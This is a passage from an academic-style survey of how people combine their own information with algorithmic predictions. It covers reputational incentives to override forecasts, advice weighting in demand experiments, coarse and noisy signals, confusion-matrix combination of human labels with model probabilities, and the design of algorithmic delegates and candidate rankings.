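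Forecasts are most accurate when high-skill workers use their own signals and low-skill workers follow the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this arrangement can't last if workers care only about their reputation. If only high-skill workers overrode the algorithm, an override would prove skill even if the forecast turned out wrong, so every worker would want to override it.

In the only stable outcome where forecasts reveal anything about skill, high-skill workers always report their own signals. When a low-skill worker's signal contradicts the algorithm, the worker follows the algorithm with probability γ and otherwise overrides it. The value of γ must make both choices equally good for the worker's reputation:

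E[manager's belief | follow] = E[manager's belief | override],

where the belief is the probability that the manager gives to the worker being high-skill. Overriding looks bold but is more likely to end in a visible mistake. If low-skill workers overrode less often, an override would become a better sign of skill and more of them would be tempted to do it.

In Weitzner's example, low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. This makes γ only 0.015, so low-skill workers almost never defer to the algorithm. The second row below shows the solution to the same equation for a much better algorithm.

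| Accuracy of low-skill worker, algorithm, high-skill worker | γ | Workers with the algorithm | Algorithm alone | Best use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 60%, 62% | 0.015 | 58.5% | 60% | 61% |
| 55%, 80%, 85% | 0.42 | 75.3% | 80% | 82.5% |

Low-skill workers follow the better algorithm more often, because an override is now more likely to be wrong and reveal their low skill. But each bad override reduces accuracy more, so the gap between workers' accuracy and what they could achieve grows from 2.5 to about 7 percentage points. Concern for reputation helps high-skill workers reach the benchmark, since they should trust their own signals anyway, but keeps low-skill workers below it.

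In both rows, the two types of worker override the algorithm about equally often. The bail judges showed the same pattern, and Weitzner suggests that concern for reputation may explain part of their behaviour. The evidence for this is weak, because the lower-skill judges gave too much weight to particular facts, which looks more like error than strategy. Weitzner also cites more direct support, a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations.

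If reputation is the cause, teaching people about the algorithm's accuracy won't solve the problem, because the low-skill workers in the model already know it is more accurate than they are. Weitzner considers hiding the algorithm's forecast from the manager, who could then judge workers only by whether they were right. Low-skill workers would then have no reason to override a forecast they believed. But the people who build and maintain an algorithm usually need to see its forecasts, so a firm may find it hard to hide them from everyone who evaluates its workers.

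## Whether people can tell the cases apart

A state-dependent rule improves decisions only if people use their side information in the cases where it matters. A doctor who adjusts some scores for delay but picks the wrong patients may do no better than one who handles every score the same way. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) hypothesized that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm about the same weight every time, whether or not they know something useful about the case.

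### One weight for every case

Their model starts from the first judgement, j, which is the answer a person would give without seeing the model's output. The final judgement is

h = w·f(x) + (1 − w)·j,

where w is the weight on the model. In naive advice weighting, w is the same in every case. In sophisticated advice weighting, w changes from case to case, and is low when the side information matters a lot and high when it matters little.

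A naive person still departs further from the model in some cases than in others, because the departure is (1 − w) times the gap between the two judgements. But a large gap can come from valuable side information or from the person's own mistake, and the naive person responds to both the same way.

The cost depends on how much the value of the side information varies. In the researchers' first experiment, people predicted the demand for products, which followed the equation

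demand = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + 0.75 × private feature + noise.

The algorithm used only the public feature, while the person also saw the private one. An algorithm that assumes the average private feature is off by 0.75 for each unit that a product's private feature differs from the average.

Suppose, for illustration, that the private feature is 20 units from its average for half of the products and 60 units for the rest, so the algorithm is off by 15 or 45. The person's first judgement is typically off by about 26 for every product, for unrelated reasons. If D is the algorithm's error and v is the mean squared error of the first judgement (here 675), the best weight on the algorithm is v/(v + D²).

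| Products | Best weight on the algorithm | Mean squared error with the best weight for each type | Mean squared error with one weight of 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| private feature minor | 0.75 | 169 | 295 |
| private feature major | 0.25 | 506 | 548 |
| all | – | 338 | 422 |

The best single weight is 0.375, and it makes the average squared error 25% higher than it needs to be. The person follows the algorithm too much when the private feature is important and too little when it isn't. Three-quarters of the extra error comes from products where the person has little to add.

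### When no weight gives the right answer

Even sophisticated weighting can only produce a number between the two being averaged. Suppose a doctor in the running example forms a first judgement from the delay alone and guesses s + 1, since the two diseases add 1 on average. A patient with both diseases has r, i and e all equal to 1, so the delay is 3 and the true risk is 5. The doctor's first judgement is 4 and the full model's score is 4.5, so no weighted average of the two can reach 5.

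Both answers are too low because the doctor has not allowed for the patient having both diseases instead of the average of one, and the model lacks information about the last unit of delay. The doctor could reach 5 by setting aside the first judgement and adding the unexpected half unit of delay to the score.

The doctor and the full model err in the same direction for a quarter of all patients. The table gives the mean squared error for several ways of using the score.

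| What the doctor does | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| keeps the first judgement | 0.5 |
| follows the score | 0.25 |
| gives the score a weight of 2/3 for every patient | 0.167 |
| uses the best weight for each patient, chosen with hindsight | 0.0625 |
| adds the unexpected part of the delay to the score | 0 |

Naive weighting does fairly well here. Any fixed weight between 1/3 and 1 beats following the score, because the doctor's errors and the model's are independent and partly cancel out. It is also easy for the doctor, who doesn't need to know which features the model used. But even someone who knew the best weight for every patient would do worse than a doctor who made the correct adjustment.

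### The demand experiments

In the first experiment, 359 online participants predicted demand for 20 products with the algorithm's predictions available. The private feature was minor for every product in one condition, major for every product in another, and minor for some products and major for others in the third.

The mixed condition best tests whether people can tell the cases apart. In the other two conditions, the private feature matters about equally for every product, so using one fixed weight is no great disadvantage. In the mixed condition, participants gave the algorithm nearly the same weight whether the private feature was major or minor, although they should have followed the algorithm much more closely when it was minor. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this bias towards naive weighting raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

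A laboratory experiment by Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), reported in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, gives indirect support for the same conclusion. Advice influenced participants' guesses regardless of how good they believed it was, even though they were paid for accuracy. The experiment concerned the quality of the advice, not the value of what participants knew themselves, but people who don't adjust for the quality of advice are unlikely to be careful about the value of their own knowledge.

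The second experiment, with 521 participants, tested two ways to help people. Telling them which feature the algorithm used ("feature transparency") reduced prediction error by 25%. They did not need to know how the algorithm turned the feature into a prediction. Telling them how much data the algorithm had learned from did not help.

The contrast makes sense if the main problem is telling cases apart. The amount of training data is a reason to trust an algorithm more or less in general, so knowing it could at most change the single weight a person gives the algorithm in every case. A person who knows that the algorithm uses the public feature and not the private one can work out that it will get products with an unusual private feature wrong.

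It also suggests that some people use naive weighting because they don't know what the algorithm has already used. They can't tell whether a fact is side information, so averaging is a reasonable precaution.

In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop people from averaging by getting them to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This reduced error by 34%. The two percentages come from different experiments, so the difference between them only roughly shows how much the extra step helped.

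The third approach avoids an error that weighting only reduces. Suppose a participant's first judgement is 25 units too low because they underestimate the effect of the public feature. If they give the algorithm a weight of 0.6, 10 units of this error remain in their final answer. If they instead start from the algorithm's prediction and change it only for the private feature, their underestimate doesn't affect the answer.

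Ibrahim, Kim and Tong had also used a person's answer as an input to the algorithm in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. They proposed asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it hasn't used, instead of asking for a forecast. They proved that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's answers contain random error.

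People may not ask for the information that would help them. In a secondary experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants undervalued explanations of an AI's predictions even when the explanations complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to a failure to reason contingently, meaning that participants didn't think through what they would do after each thing the explanation might reveal. If so, few people may look at a list of features that an organisation offers only on request.

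### How far the results carry over

The participants were online workers predicting demand for products they had no experience of. Professionals may weight algorithms differently. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people follow advice more when it comes from an algorithm than from a person, but that experienced professionals rely on algorithmic advice less than lay people do. This is a difference in average weight, however, and professionals could give the model less weight than lay people do while varying that weight just as little from case to case.

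With only two features, a participant can also remember that the algorithm uses one and not the other, while a doctor with a list of forty inputs may struggle to say what is missing. A list is also less useful when some of the inputs are proxies. Suppose a doctor learns that the full model uses race, income and two diseases, but not delay. If the doctor concludes that the score contains nothing about delay and adds all of it, the mean squared error is 2.75. Adding only the difference from the average delay gives an error of 0.5. The naive weight of 2/3 does better than either, with an error of 0.167. The list helps only if the doctor also realises that race and income predict delay.

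Finally, the algorithm in the experiments made the best possible use of its data. Participants had nothing to gain from disagreeing with it about the public feature, so telling them to consider only private information could do no harm. The same instruction could be harmful with a worse algorithm. In Allegheny County, the model used by child-welfare workers sometimes received zeros in place of a family's history, and the workers could correct it only by disagreeing about facts it was supposed to have. Workers told to depart from the score only for facts outside the model's features would have left these errors uncorrected.

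### Professionals in the field

Several field studies of professionals have found that human judgement improved on an algorithm, which looks at first like evidence against naive weighting. The largest, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), reports an experiment at a US chain of car parts shops. An algorithm decided what to stock, and merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could override its input forecasts. Allowing overrides raised profits by an average of 4.92% compared with using the algorithm alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products but only 24 merchants.

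The merchants' changes were most valuable for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. A naive person, who gives the algorithm the same weight for every product, can produce much the same pattern, so it does not establish that the merchants knew when their judgement was needed. In the demand example, a weight of 0.375 on the algorithm cuts the mean squared error from 2,025 to 548 when the private feature is major, and raises it from 225 to 295 when it is minor. The person adds value only where the algorithm is weak, despite treating both kinds of product alike. An algorithm is likely to be weak for products with little sales history, so the merchants could have gained most on these without treating them differently. Testing this would require comparing the weights they gave the algorithm for new and established products.

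Research on lending gives more evidence about what professionals respond to. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of recent research in *Management Science*, describes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. In all four versions, the combination did better than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. The benefit was significantly larger when evaluators noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and treated these as a reason to override it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Tian Lu about the same experiment, adds that loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when they were encouraged to question the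 recommendations than when they accepted them automatically.

This is better evidence than the merchants' profits that some professionals can tell cases apart, because it identifies a cue they used. But that cue, an inconsistency, is a sign that the algorithm has made a mistake. Such mistakes are easier to recognise than cases where the algorithm is working properly but lacks one important fact. A doctor looking for contradictions in the full model's score would find none, even though the score is wrong by half a unit for every patient.

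Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* comes closest to testing feature transparency with professionals. In their field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both extensive information about applicants and explanations from the machine. They also noticed correlations in the data that they had overlooked before. The explanations included more than lists of features, so the study doesn't replicate the demand experiment, but it fits the idea that people use their own information better when they know how the machine has used the rest.

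Professionals must also collect the side information and have a reason to use it honestly. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information, which is hard to reduce to numbers, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. The data come from loan records, not an experiment, so officers who collect more soft information may also be better at their jobs in other ways.

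Ride-hailing drivers also vary how much they follow an algorithm. The *Management Science* overview describes a field study by Liu and colleagues of a system that recommended where drivers should go. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their past experience of that place at that time of day, or with what other drivers were doing. These drivers clearly don't follow the never rule. But a naive person also departs further from a model when it conflicts with their experience, and the conflict doesn't show that the driver's experience was the better guide.

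This is fairly good evidence that professionals' overrides can be valuable. It is still mostly unknown whether professionals recognise the cases where overriding helps, or just apply the same weight in every case and benefit where the algorithm is poor. Repeating the mixed condition with professionals would answer this, but none of these field studies does so.

### Why overrides don't reveal the rule

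This is difficult partly because an organisation's records usually contain only the model's output and the final decision, and very different rules can lead to the same decision. Suppose the reduced model, with its constant at 1.5, gives a patient a score of 2.5, the delay is 3, and the doctor's final estimate is 4. At least three rules would produce that estimate.

| Rule | Final estimate with a score of 2.5 and a delay of 3 | Final estimate with a score of 3.5 and a delay of 0 |
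|---|---|---|
| add half of the delay | 4 | 3.5 |
| add the delay minus its average of 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| ignore the score and guess the delay plus 1 | 4 | 1 |

A second patient is enough to tell these three doctors apart, but only if the observer knows the delays. Otherwise, the observer sees only that one doctor raised the first score by 1.5, and almost any rule can explain that with a suitable guess about what the doctor knew.

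Cases without an override are no clearer, because a doctor who accepts a score may have worked out that the delay matched the model's assumption. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that people follow the never rule.

Asking people for a first judgement before they see the model's output helps a great deal. In the weighting model, the override is (1 − w)(j − f(x)). If a person raises a score by 1, they may have given the model no weight and disagreed with it by 1, or given it a weight of 0.75 and disagreed by 4. Once j is known, the weight follows:

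w = (h − j) / (f(x) − j).

Asking people for a first judgement may change the behaviour being measured, because people who have committed to an answer may be more reluctant to leave it. The ratio also becomes erratic when the first judgement is close to the model's output, since a tiny change in the final answer then produces a large change in the measured weight.

The measured weight that people give to advice depends on how researchers calculate it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured in two ways how far people's forecasts moved towards advice. For advice from a human expert, one equation fitted to all the forecasts gave a weight of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). The average of the individual ratios was 0.44, after the researchers dropped cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast and limited the remaining ratios to the range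 0 to 1. Researchers could easily mistake a difference of this size between two groups of people for a difference in their rules for using advice.

Cutting off the ratios can also hide the people who combine information best. The doctor in the earlier example had a first judgement of 4, saw a score of 4.5 and could reach the true risk of 5 by adding the unexpected part of the delay. The formula would give that doctor a weight of 2, but the cut-off would reduce it to 1, the same weight as a doctor who had accepted the score unchanged.

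If the value of a person's side information never changes, even accurate weights can't show whether the person is naive, because a sophisticated person would also use a constant weight. The researcher has to include cases where the side information matters a lot and cases where it matters little, and know which are which, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did in the mixed condition.

Researchers can test whether people allow for what each model already contains by showing them several models. For example, the patient with one disease and a delay of 3 has a true risk of 4, but the full model gives a score of 3.5 and the reduced model gives 2.5. A doctor who allows for each model's features gives 4 with either model. A doctor who always adds the delay minus its average gives 5 with the full model and 4 with the reduced one. If researchers showed only the reduced model, these two doctors would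 give identical answers for every patient. A naive doctor with a first judgement of 4 and a weight of 0.5 would give 3.75 with the full model and 3.25 with the reduced one. Researchers would have to assign the models at random to different doctors or leave a long gap between readings, so that doctors don't repeat an answer they remember.

Outcomes are needed to tell whether the departures are any good. Alur and colleagues' tests use outcomes to show that people add information, but they can't show how people combine it with the score, since a person may have valuable information and still give it the wrong weight.

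When decisions also affect outcomes, even a complete record of features, actions and results may not show whether a person targets their decisions well. Schechtman and colleagues proved this for college advising by constructing two causal models that produce exactly the same data, although the adviser targets help expertly in only one of them. Written notes like those the college advisers kept are an easy way to record information the model lacks, though people may leave out facts that influenced them.

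An organisation doesn't always need to know the rule. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky divided the fact-checking between people and the AI without knowing the rule, because they assumed that people would respond to a given estimate the same way under any policy. But a designer who plans to remove proxies from a model, or to train it for people who will adjust its output, is changing what a given score means and so must predict how people will respond to scores they have never seen.

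## When the human's signal is coarse

So far, the doctor in the running example has known the exact length of the delay. Real patients seldom report it that precisely. They may say "since the weekend", misremember the day, or arrive unconscious. A vague or mistaken answer may still be useful side information, but how the doctor should use it depends on what is wrong with it.

### Four kinds of imperfect signal

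- **Coarse:** the signal merges values, so the doctor learns only whether the delay was short (0 or 1) or long (2 or 3).
- **Noisy:** random errors make patients overstate or understate the delay by half a unit, equally often.
- **Biased:** the signal is wrong in the same direction on average. Patients are embarrassed about having waited, so they all report one unit too little.
- **Missing:** some patients give no answer at all.

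If the doctor knows about the bias, it does no harm, because the doctor can add the unit back. If the doctor doesn't know and adds the reported delay to the reduced model's score, with the constant at 0, every estimate is too low by 1 and the mean squared error is 1.

How much a missing signal increases the error depends on what replaces it. Suppose a quarter of patients can't say how long they waited, and the doctor gets the rest exactly right. If the doctor adds nothing to the same score for the patients who can't answer, the error over all patients is 0.75. If the doctor assumes the average delay of 1.5 for them, the error falls to 0.1875, and if the doctor uses the full model's score for them, it falls to 0.0625. These figures assume that patients who can't answer waited about as long as everyone else. If the unconscious patients tend to be those who waited longest, the lack of an answer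 suggests a long wait.

Formal models often treat errors in judgement as random noise. Byun and Wilder, for example, model the human's judgement and the AI's as the truth plus normally distributed errors, however complicated the thinking behind each judgement. The error in a coarse signal, by contrast, depends entirely on the true value.

Hilgard and colleagues use a coarse signal, s′, that is 2 for a long delay and 0 for a short one. The same delay always gives the same value, so s′ has no random part, although they describe it as "coarse, noisy" in their appendix. It is biased, because it averages 1 while the true delay averages 1.5.

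### Blackwell's theorem

Someone who reasons correctly can never gain from having a signal's values merged, which follows from a theorem David Blackwell published in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). One signal is a garbling of another if a person could produce it from the other without learning more about the truth, for instance by merging values or adding random errors. The short-or-long label is a garbling of the exact delay, because anyone who knows the delay can work out the label.

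According to the theorem, a signal A is at least as useful as a signal B for every possible decision if and only if B is a garbling of A. For example, a doctor who knows the exact delay can't do worse than one who knows only the label, because the first doctor could always work out the label and decide from that alone. It is less obvious that if B is not a garbling of A, B must be better for some decision. The 1951 result covered signals with a finite number of possible values, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

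Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. The coarse delay and the noisy delay are both garblings of the exact delay, but neither is a garbling of the other. If the doctor needs to know whether the delay was at least 2, the coarse signal is always right and the noisy one leads to a mistake for about 19% of patients. If the doctor needs to know whether the delay was 3, the coarse signal doesn't help, and the best policy with it is to answer "no" for everybody, which is wrong for 12.5% of patients. The noisy signal halves that error rate to 6.25%.

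The theorem doesn't cover people who reason imperfectly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example that can be adapted to medicine. A patient has an even chance of being ill. Treatment is worth 20 if the patient is ill and −30 if not, so it makes sense only when the chance of illness is above 60%. A test has three equally common results, which should put the chance at 0%, 62.5% or 87.5%. A doctor who underreacts moves only halfway from 50% to the correct figure.

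| Test | Correct probabilities | Doctor's probabilities | Doctor treats after | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three results | 0%, 62.5%, 87.5% | 25%, 56.25%, 68.75% | the highest result | 4.58 |
| top two results merged | 0%, 75% | 25%, 62.5% | the higher result | 5 |

A correct reasoner gets 5 from either test, but the underreacting doctor gets 5 only from the coarser one, because the merged result is just strong enough to overcome the underreaction. This is one argument for coarsening what a model shows people.

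A person who underreacts to information may waste it in this way but, as Whitmeyer notes from earlier work, is never worse off than without it. Overreacting can leave a person worse off. Suppose a positive result should put the chance of illness at 56.25%, but the doctor takes it to mean 62.5%. The doctor then treats everyone who tests positive, at an average loss of 1.875 each, and would have done better without the test.

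Whitmeyer proves that this problem is general. If people distort the correct probabilities in the same way whatever the signal, there is always a decision for which they do better with a less informative signal, except in some special cases with only two possible states of the world.

In the running example, adding s′ instead of the exact delay to the full model's score reduces the doctor's error from 2.75 to 1.75. The coarser signal helps only because it is half a unit lower on average, and this doctor was adding too much. Once the doctor subtracts the average overestimate, the exact delay is better again, with an error of 0.5 compared with 0.75 for s′.

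### Coarseness makes the proxies useful again

The reduced model with its constant at 0 is ideal for a doctor who always adds the exact delay. If the doctor adds s′ instead, the best constant is 0.5, which corrects the bias. The estimate is then half a unit too high when the delay is 0 or 2, and half a unit too low when it is 1 or 3, so the error is 0.25. The hospital could get the same result by giving the doctor the full model and having them ignore the delay.

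Some of this error comes from treating the labels 0 and 2 as measurements. Patients labelled 0 waited 0.75 units on average, and those labelled 2 waited 2.25. A doctor who added the average for each patient's label to the reduced model's score, with the constant at 0, would have an error of 0.1875. The error also depends on where the cut-off is. If the doctor knew only whether there had been any delay, the error would be at least 0.43.

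The proxies can reduce the error further. Suppose the model gives half a point each for race and income, and the doctor adds half of s′:

h = c + d + 0.5 + (r + i)/2 + s′/2.

The error is now 0.125. Half of all patients have exactly one of the two characteristics, so their delay is either 1 or 2. The label shows which, so the estimate for them is right. For the other patients, the label adds nothing to what race and income already imply, and the estimate is off by 0.5. No estimate based only on the record and the label can have a lower error.

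However, the proxies are useful only if the doctor gives s′ less than full weight. After the doctor adds all of s′, the part of the delay still missing is 1 if the delay is odd and 0 if it is even. Race and income can't help predict this, because e is equally likely to make the delay odd or even. Giving r + i any nonzero weight w therefore raises the error by w²/2, even if the designer adjusts the constant.

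The state-dependent doctors of Hilgard and colleagues reached 95.1% accuracy with this coarse signal in the original simulation when the model was trained for them. Here, they happen to add half of s′, which is the right weight. If half of the doctors instead add all of s′ and the rest add none, the error is 0.625, higher than with the full model alone.

The next table gives the lowest possible errors, which only an ideal agent would reach. The noisy delay is the true delay plus or minus 0.5.

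| What the ideal agent sees | Exact delay | Coarse delay | Noisy delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| delay | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| reduced model's score and delay | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| full model's score and delay | 0.1125 | 0.1667 | 0.1641 |
| full model's score, delay and patient's record | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

An ideal doctor who can't see the record should prefer the reduced model if they know the delay exactly, and the full model if their knowledge of it is coarse or noisy. A designer who removes proxies because doctors know the delay should therefore check how precisely the doctors know it.

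### Asking again

A single reading of the noisy delay gives almost the same errors as the coarse one. A doctor who adds the whole reading to the reduced model's score, with the constant at 0, has an error of 0.25. The error is 0.125 if the doctor adds half the reading to the score of a model with half a point for each proxy and a suitable constant.

Asking again helps the doctor when the signal is noisy, but not when it is coarse. If the patient, a relative and the ambulance crew make independent errors in estimating the delay, averaging their answers cancels some of the noise. Adding the average of four readings to the reduced model's score gives an error of 0.0625, and 16 readings bring it below 0.02. Asking four people whether the delay was short or long just gives the same label four times.

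Asking another question with a different cut-off helps when the signal is coarse. If the doctor asks whether the delay was at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3, the number of yeses is the exact delay. A second doctor can add a lot by using a different cut-off from the first, but adds nothing by using the same one.

If a signal is both noisy and coarse, asking repeatedly can remove some of the coarseness as well as the noise. Suppose patients misjudge the delay by half a unit in either direction and then say whether it was at least 2. Patients with a true delay of 2 will say yes about half the time, while each of the others will always give the same answer. Asking repeatedly can therefore identify the patients with a delay of 2, which lowers the lowest possible error with the reduced model from 0.1875 to about 0.094. This only works if the errors are independent, and a patient who has settled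 on the wrong day will probably name it every time.

### When people give only a label

Many records contain a person's conclusion but not how sure they were. A radiologist ticks "pneumonia" whether the case was obvious or a close call. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) gives a formula for combining a bare label like this with a model's probabilities, so the person never has to decide how much to trust the model.

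The method needs a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often people choose each label for each true category. Let φᵢⱼ be the probability that a person chooses label i when the truth is j, and let mⱼ be the model's probability for category j, after a correction for overconfidence. If the person chooses i, the combined probability of j is

φᵢⱼ mⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖ mₖ.

In one example, a person looked at a distorted photograph of a bear and answered "dog". The model gave "bear" a probability of 0.78 after correction. The formula combined the two and lowered this to 0.74, so the final answer was still right.

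Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two collections of images that online workers had labelled, using one worker's label for each image.

| Images | Model's error rate | Person's error rate | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| small photographs in 10 categories | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| distorted photographs in 16 categories | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

The combination made about a third fewer mistakes than the person alone, even though the model was less accurate than the person. It needed only ten images with known answers to beat both, because the method starts from a reasonable guess about the confusion matrix and then adjusts it. Another version worked without any known answers when it had more human labels.

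A label alone from the person is enough only because the model reports how confident it is. Suppose there are two categories and the person is right 90% of the time in each. Their label then always counts as odds of 9 to 1, whether they were certain or guessing. The model's answer should replace the person's when the two disagree and the model is more than 90% sure, and those cases make the combination more accurate than the person alone. If the model also gave only a label, and was right 89% of the time, the best policy would be to follow the person whenever the two disagreed, which is no better than using the person alone. In the experiments, combining the person's label with only a label from the model failed on the small photographs, and on the distorted ones it worked only with a large number of known answers.

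The model's confidence also has to be accurate. Kerrigan and colleagues raised and lowered one model's confidence without changing its answers. When the model was overconfident, the formula nearly always gave the model's answer, and the combined error rate approached the model's. When the model was underconfident, the combined error rate approached the person's.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that a single confusion matrix is enough only if the person's answers are independent of the model's once the truth is known. Otherwise, the person's error rates would change with the model's output. The dependence was fairly weak in the two image collections. A radiologist and an AI that misread the same shadow on an X-ray would violate the independence assumption, and the formula would count their shared evidence twice, as a person might.

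*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a different obstacle in some of its datasets, where the model's confidence in its right answers overlapped heavily with its confidence in its wrong ones. In the extreme case, a model is 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly accurate on average, but it doesn't help decide when to prefer the person's answer. When the overlap is heavy, the model's probabilities are hardly more useful than its labels alone.

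Strictly speaking, the workers had no side information, because they and the models looked at the same images. The formula would treat a label the same way if the label reflected something the model couldn't see, such as how long a patient had waited. But the label would carry only a small part of that information, since a doctor's "admit" doesn't reveal whether the patient waited two hours or four days.

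The ChatBench data give some idea of what such summaries lose. Kong and colleagues' simulated rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the chatbot's success rate on the question. It was more accurate than the real workers who used GPT-4o, but 1.4 percentage points less accurate than those who used the weaker chatbot, Llama-3.1-8b.

Kong and colleagues attribute the difference to the workers having read the chatbot's actual answer, which let them judge its reasoning. The success rate combines every conversation about a question, good or bad, into one number. Seeing the actual answer matters more when a chatbot often makes mistakes, because there are more bad answers to catch. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it separately, for example by hiding the reasoning from some workers. The difference is also small. With about 1,100 pairs of answers for Llama, 1.4 points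 is about 15 answers, and some of that may be chance.

### When people see only broad categories

People often can't examine a case closely before deciding whether to let a machine handle it. A driver who switches on automatic driving knows that it is raining and the road is busy, but not what is around the next bend. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, model this by grouping cases into categories. Cases that look the same to the person form one human category, and cases that the machine can't tell apart form one machine category. The person knows only the human category and either acts or hands the case over completely. After a handover, the machine acts on the information it has, and nobody reviews the result.

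One of their examples is a shopping agent that needs to determine the highest price worth paying for an item. The user knows their preferences and how urgently they need the item, and the agent has information about the market. The grid below uses numbers from another of their examples. Each cell is the right price for one combination, and all 16 combinations are equally common.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | User's best guess |
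|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Need B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Need C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 |

The user sees only the row, so their best guess is the row's average. An ordinary agent sees only the column and uses the column's average. In row C, the user is always right and the agent's guess is often far too low, so the user should handle those purchases and delegate the rest to the agent.

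The designer can then improve the agent by leaving row C out of its averages, since the agent will never handle those purchases. For Market 1, the agent's price falls from 14 to 5.33, which is much closer to the right prices in the other three rows.

| Who decides | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| user, always | 204 |
| ordinary agent, always | 202 |
| user in row C, ordinary agent otherwise | 54.5 |
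| user in row C, redesigned agent otherwise | 5.3 |
| redesigned agent, always | 268 |

The redesigned agent is the worst choice in the table if it works alone and the best if the user works with it. The user's knowledge is too coarse to set most prices but enough to tell when the agent will fail.

There is no upper limit on how much redesigning the agent can help. Consider an example with two rows and two columns, where the right answers are 0 and 1 in the first row and 0 and 100 in the second. If the agent averages each column, the team's error is about 613. If it instead gives the right answers for the second row and leaves the first to the user, the error falls to 0.125.

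Choosing which categories to give the agent is difficult. With 4 human categories there are 16 possible choices, but with 30 there are more than a billion. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. Efficient methods do exist for some cases, such as when the right answer is the sum of two independent parts, one that the human can see and one that the machine can see, or when the human or the machine has only a few features that the other lacks.

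A designer could also start with an ordinary agent, see when people use it, retrain it for those cases and repeat. This process always converges, but not necessarily to the best design. In one example, it ends with an agent that does nearly the opposite of what the best one does. In simulations where the right answer was a sum of independent features, the results were close to the best possible once there were enough features.

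All this assumes that people know, for each category, whether they or the machine does better on average. They could learn this from experience, but they might need many cases in each category, and every redesign of the machine would make some of that experience outdated.

Handing cases over to a model also wastes information that could be combined with the model's output. Suppose the doctor in the running example knows only the label s′ and must either estimate the risk from it or leave the patient to a model. The doctor's error would be 0.6875 for either label, compared with 0.25 for the full model, so the doctor should hand over every patient. The label then never affects a decision, although combining it properly with the full model's score and the record would have halved the error.

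### A ranking and one yes-or-no fact

Recruitment websites give employers a ranked list of candidates, which is itself a coarse signal because it shows the order of the candidates but not the size of the gaps between them. The employer may also know one fact about each candidate, such as whether they already have a job. In *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) study an employer who must use these two signals to choose one candidate to interview. They call candidates with a job "busy" and the others "free". Busy candidates are less likely to accept an offer, but they also tend to be better, since other firms have hired them.

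Most of the analysis assumes one outstanding candidate among several equally ordinary ones. The best choice is then either the highest-ranked free candidate or the highest-ranked busy one. To choose between them, the employer compares how strongly being busy suggests quality with how much it reduces the candidate's value.

Suppose ordinary candidates are worth nothing to the employer. The outstanding candidate has a 10% chance of being free, and each ordinary candidate has a 40% chance, so an ordinary candidate's odds of being free are six times as high. If being busy halves a candidate's value, the employer should favor busy candidates by a factor of 6/2 = 3. The employer should therefore choose a busy candidate further down the list over a free one at the top, as long as the outstanding candidate is at most three times as likely to be in first place as in that lower place.

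If the ranking puts the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time and second 25% of the time, the employer should choose a busy candidate in second place over a free one in first. If a better ranking changes these figures to 70% and 15%, the ratio between them is above three, and the employer should take the top candidate. As rankings become more accurate, employers don't look as far down the list for the kind of candidate they prefer.

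Donahue and colleagues prove that greater accuracy always benefits employers who use this strategy, but its effects on everyone else are mixed. An employer who prefers free candidates chooses busy ones more often as accuracy rises, partly because the top candidates are more likely to be busy and partly because the employer no longer looks as far down the ranking for a free one. As a result, people without a job may get fewer interviews. When an employer prefers busy candidates, greater accuracy can make the employer choose them more or less often. Choosing busy candidates isn't always bad for candidates as a group, since people who already have a job can use a second offer to negotiate better pay.

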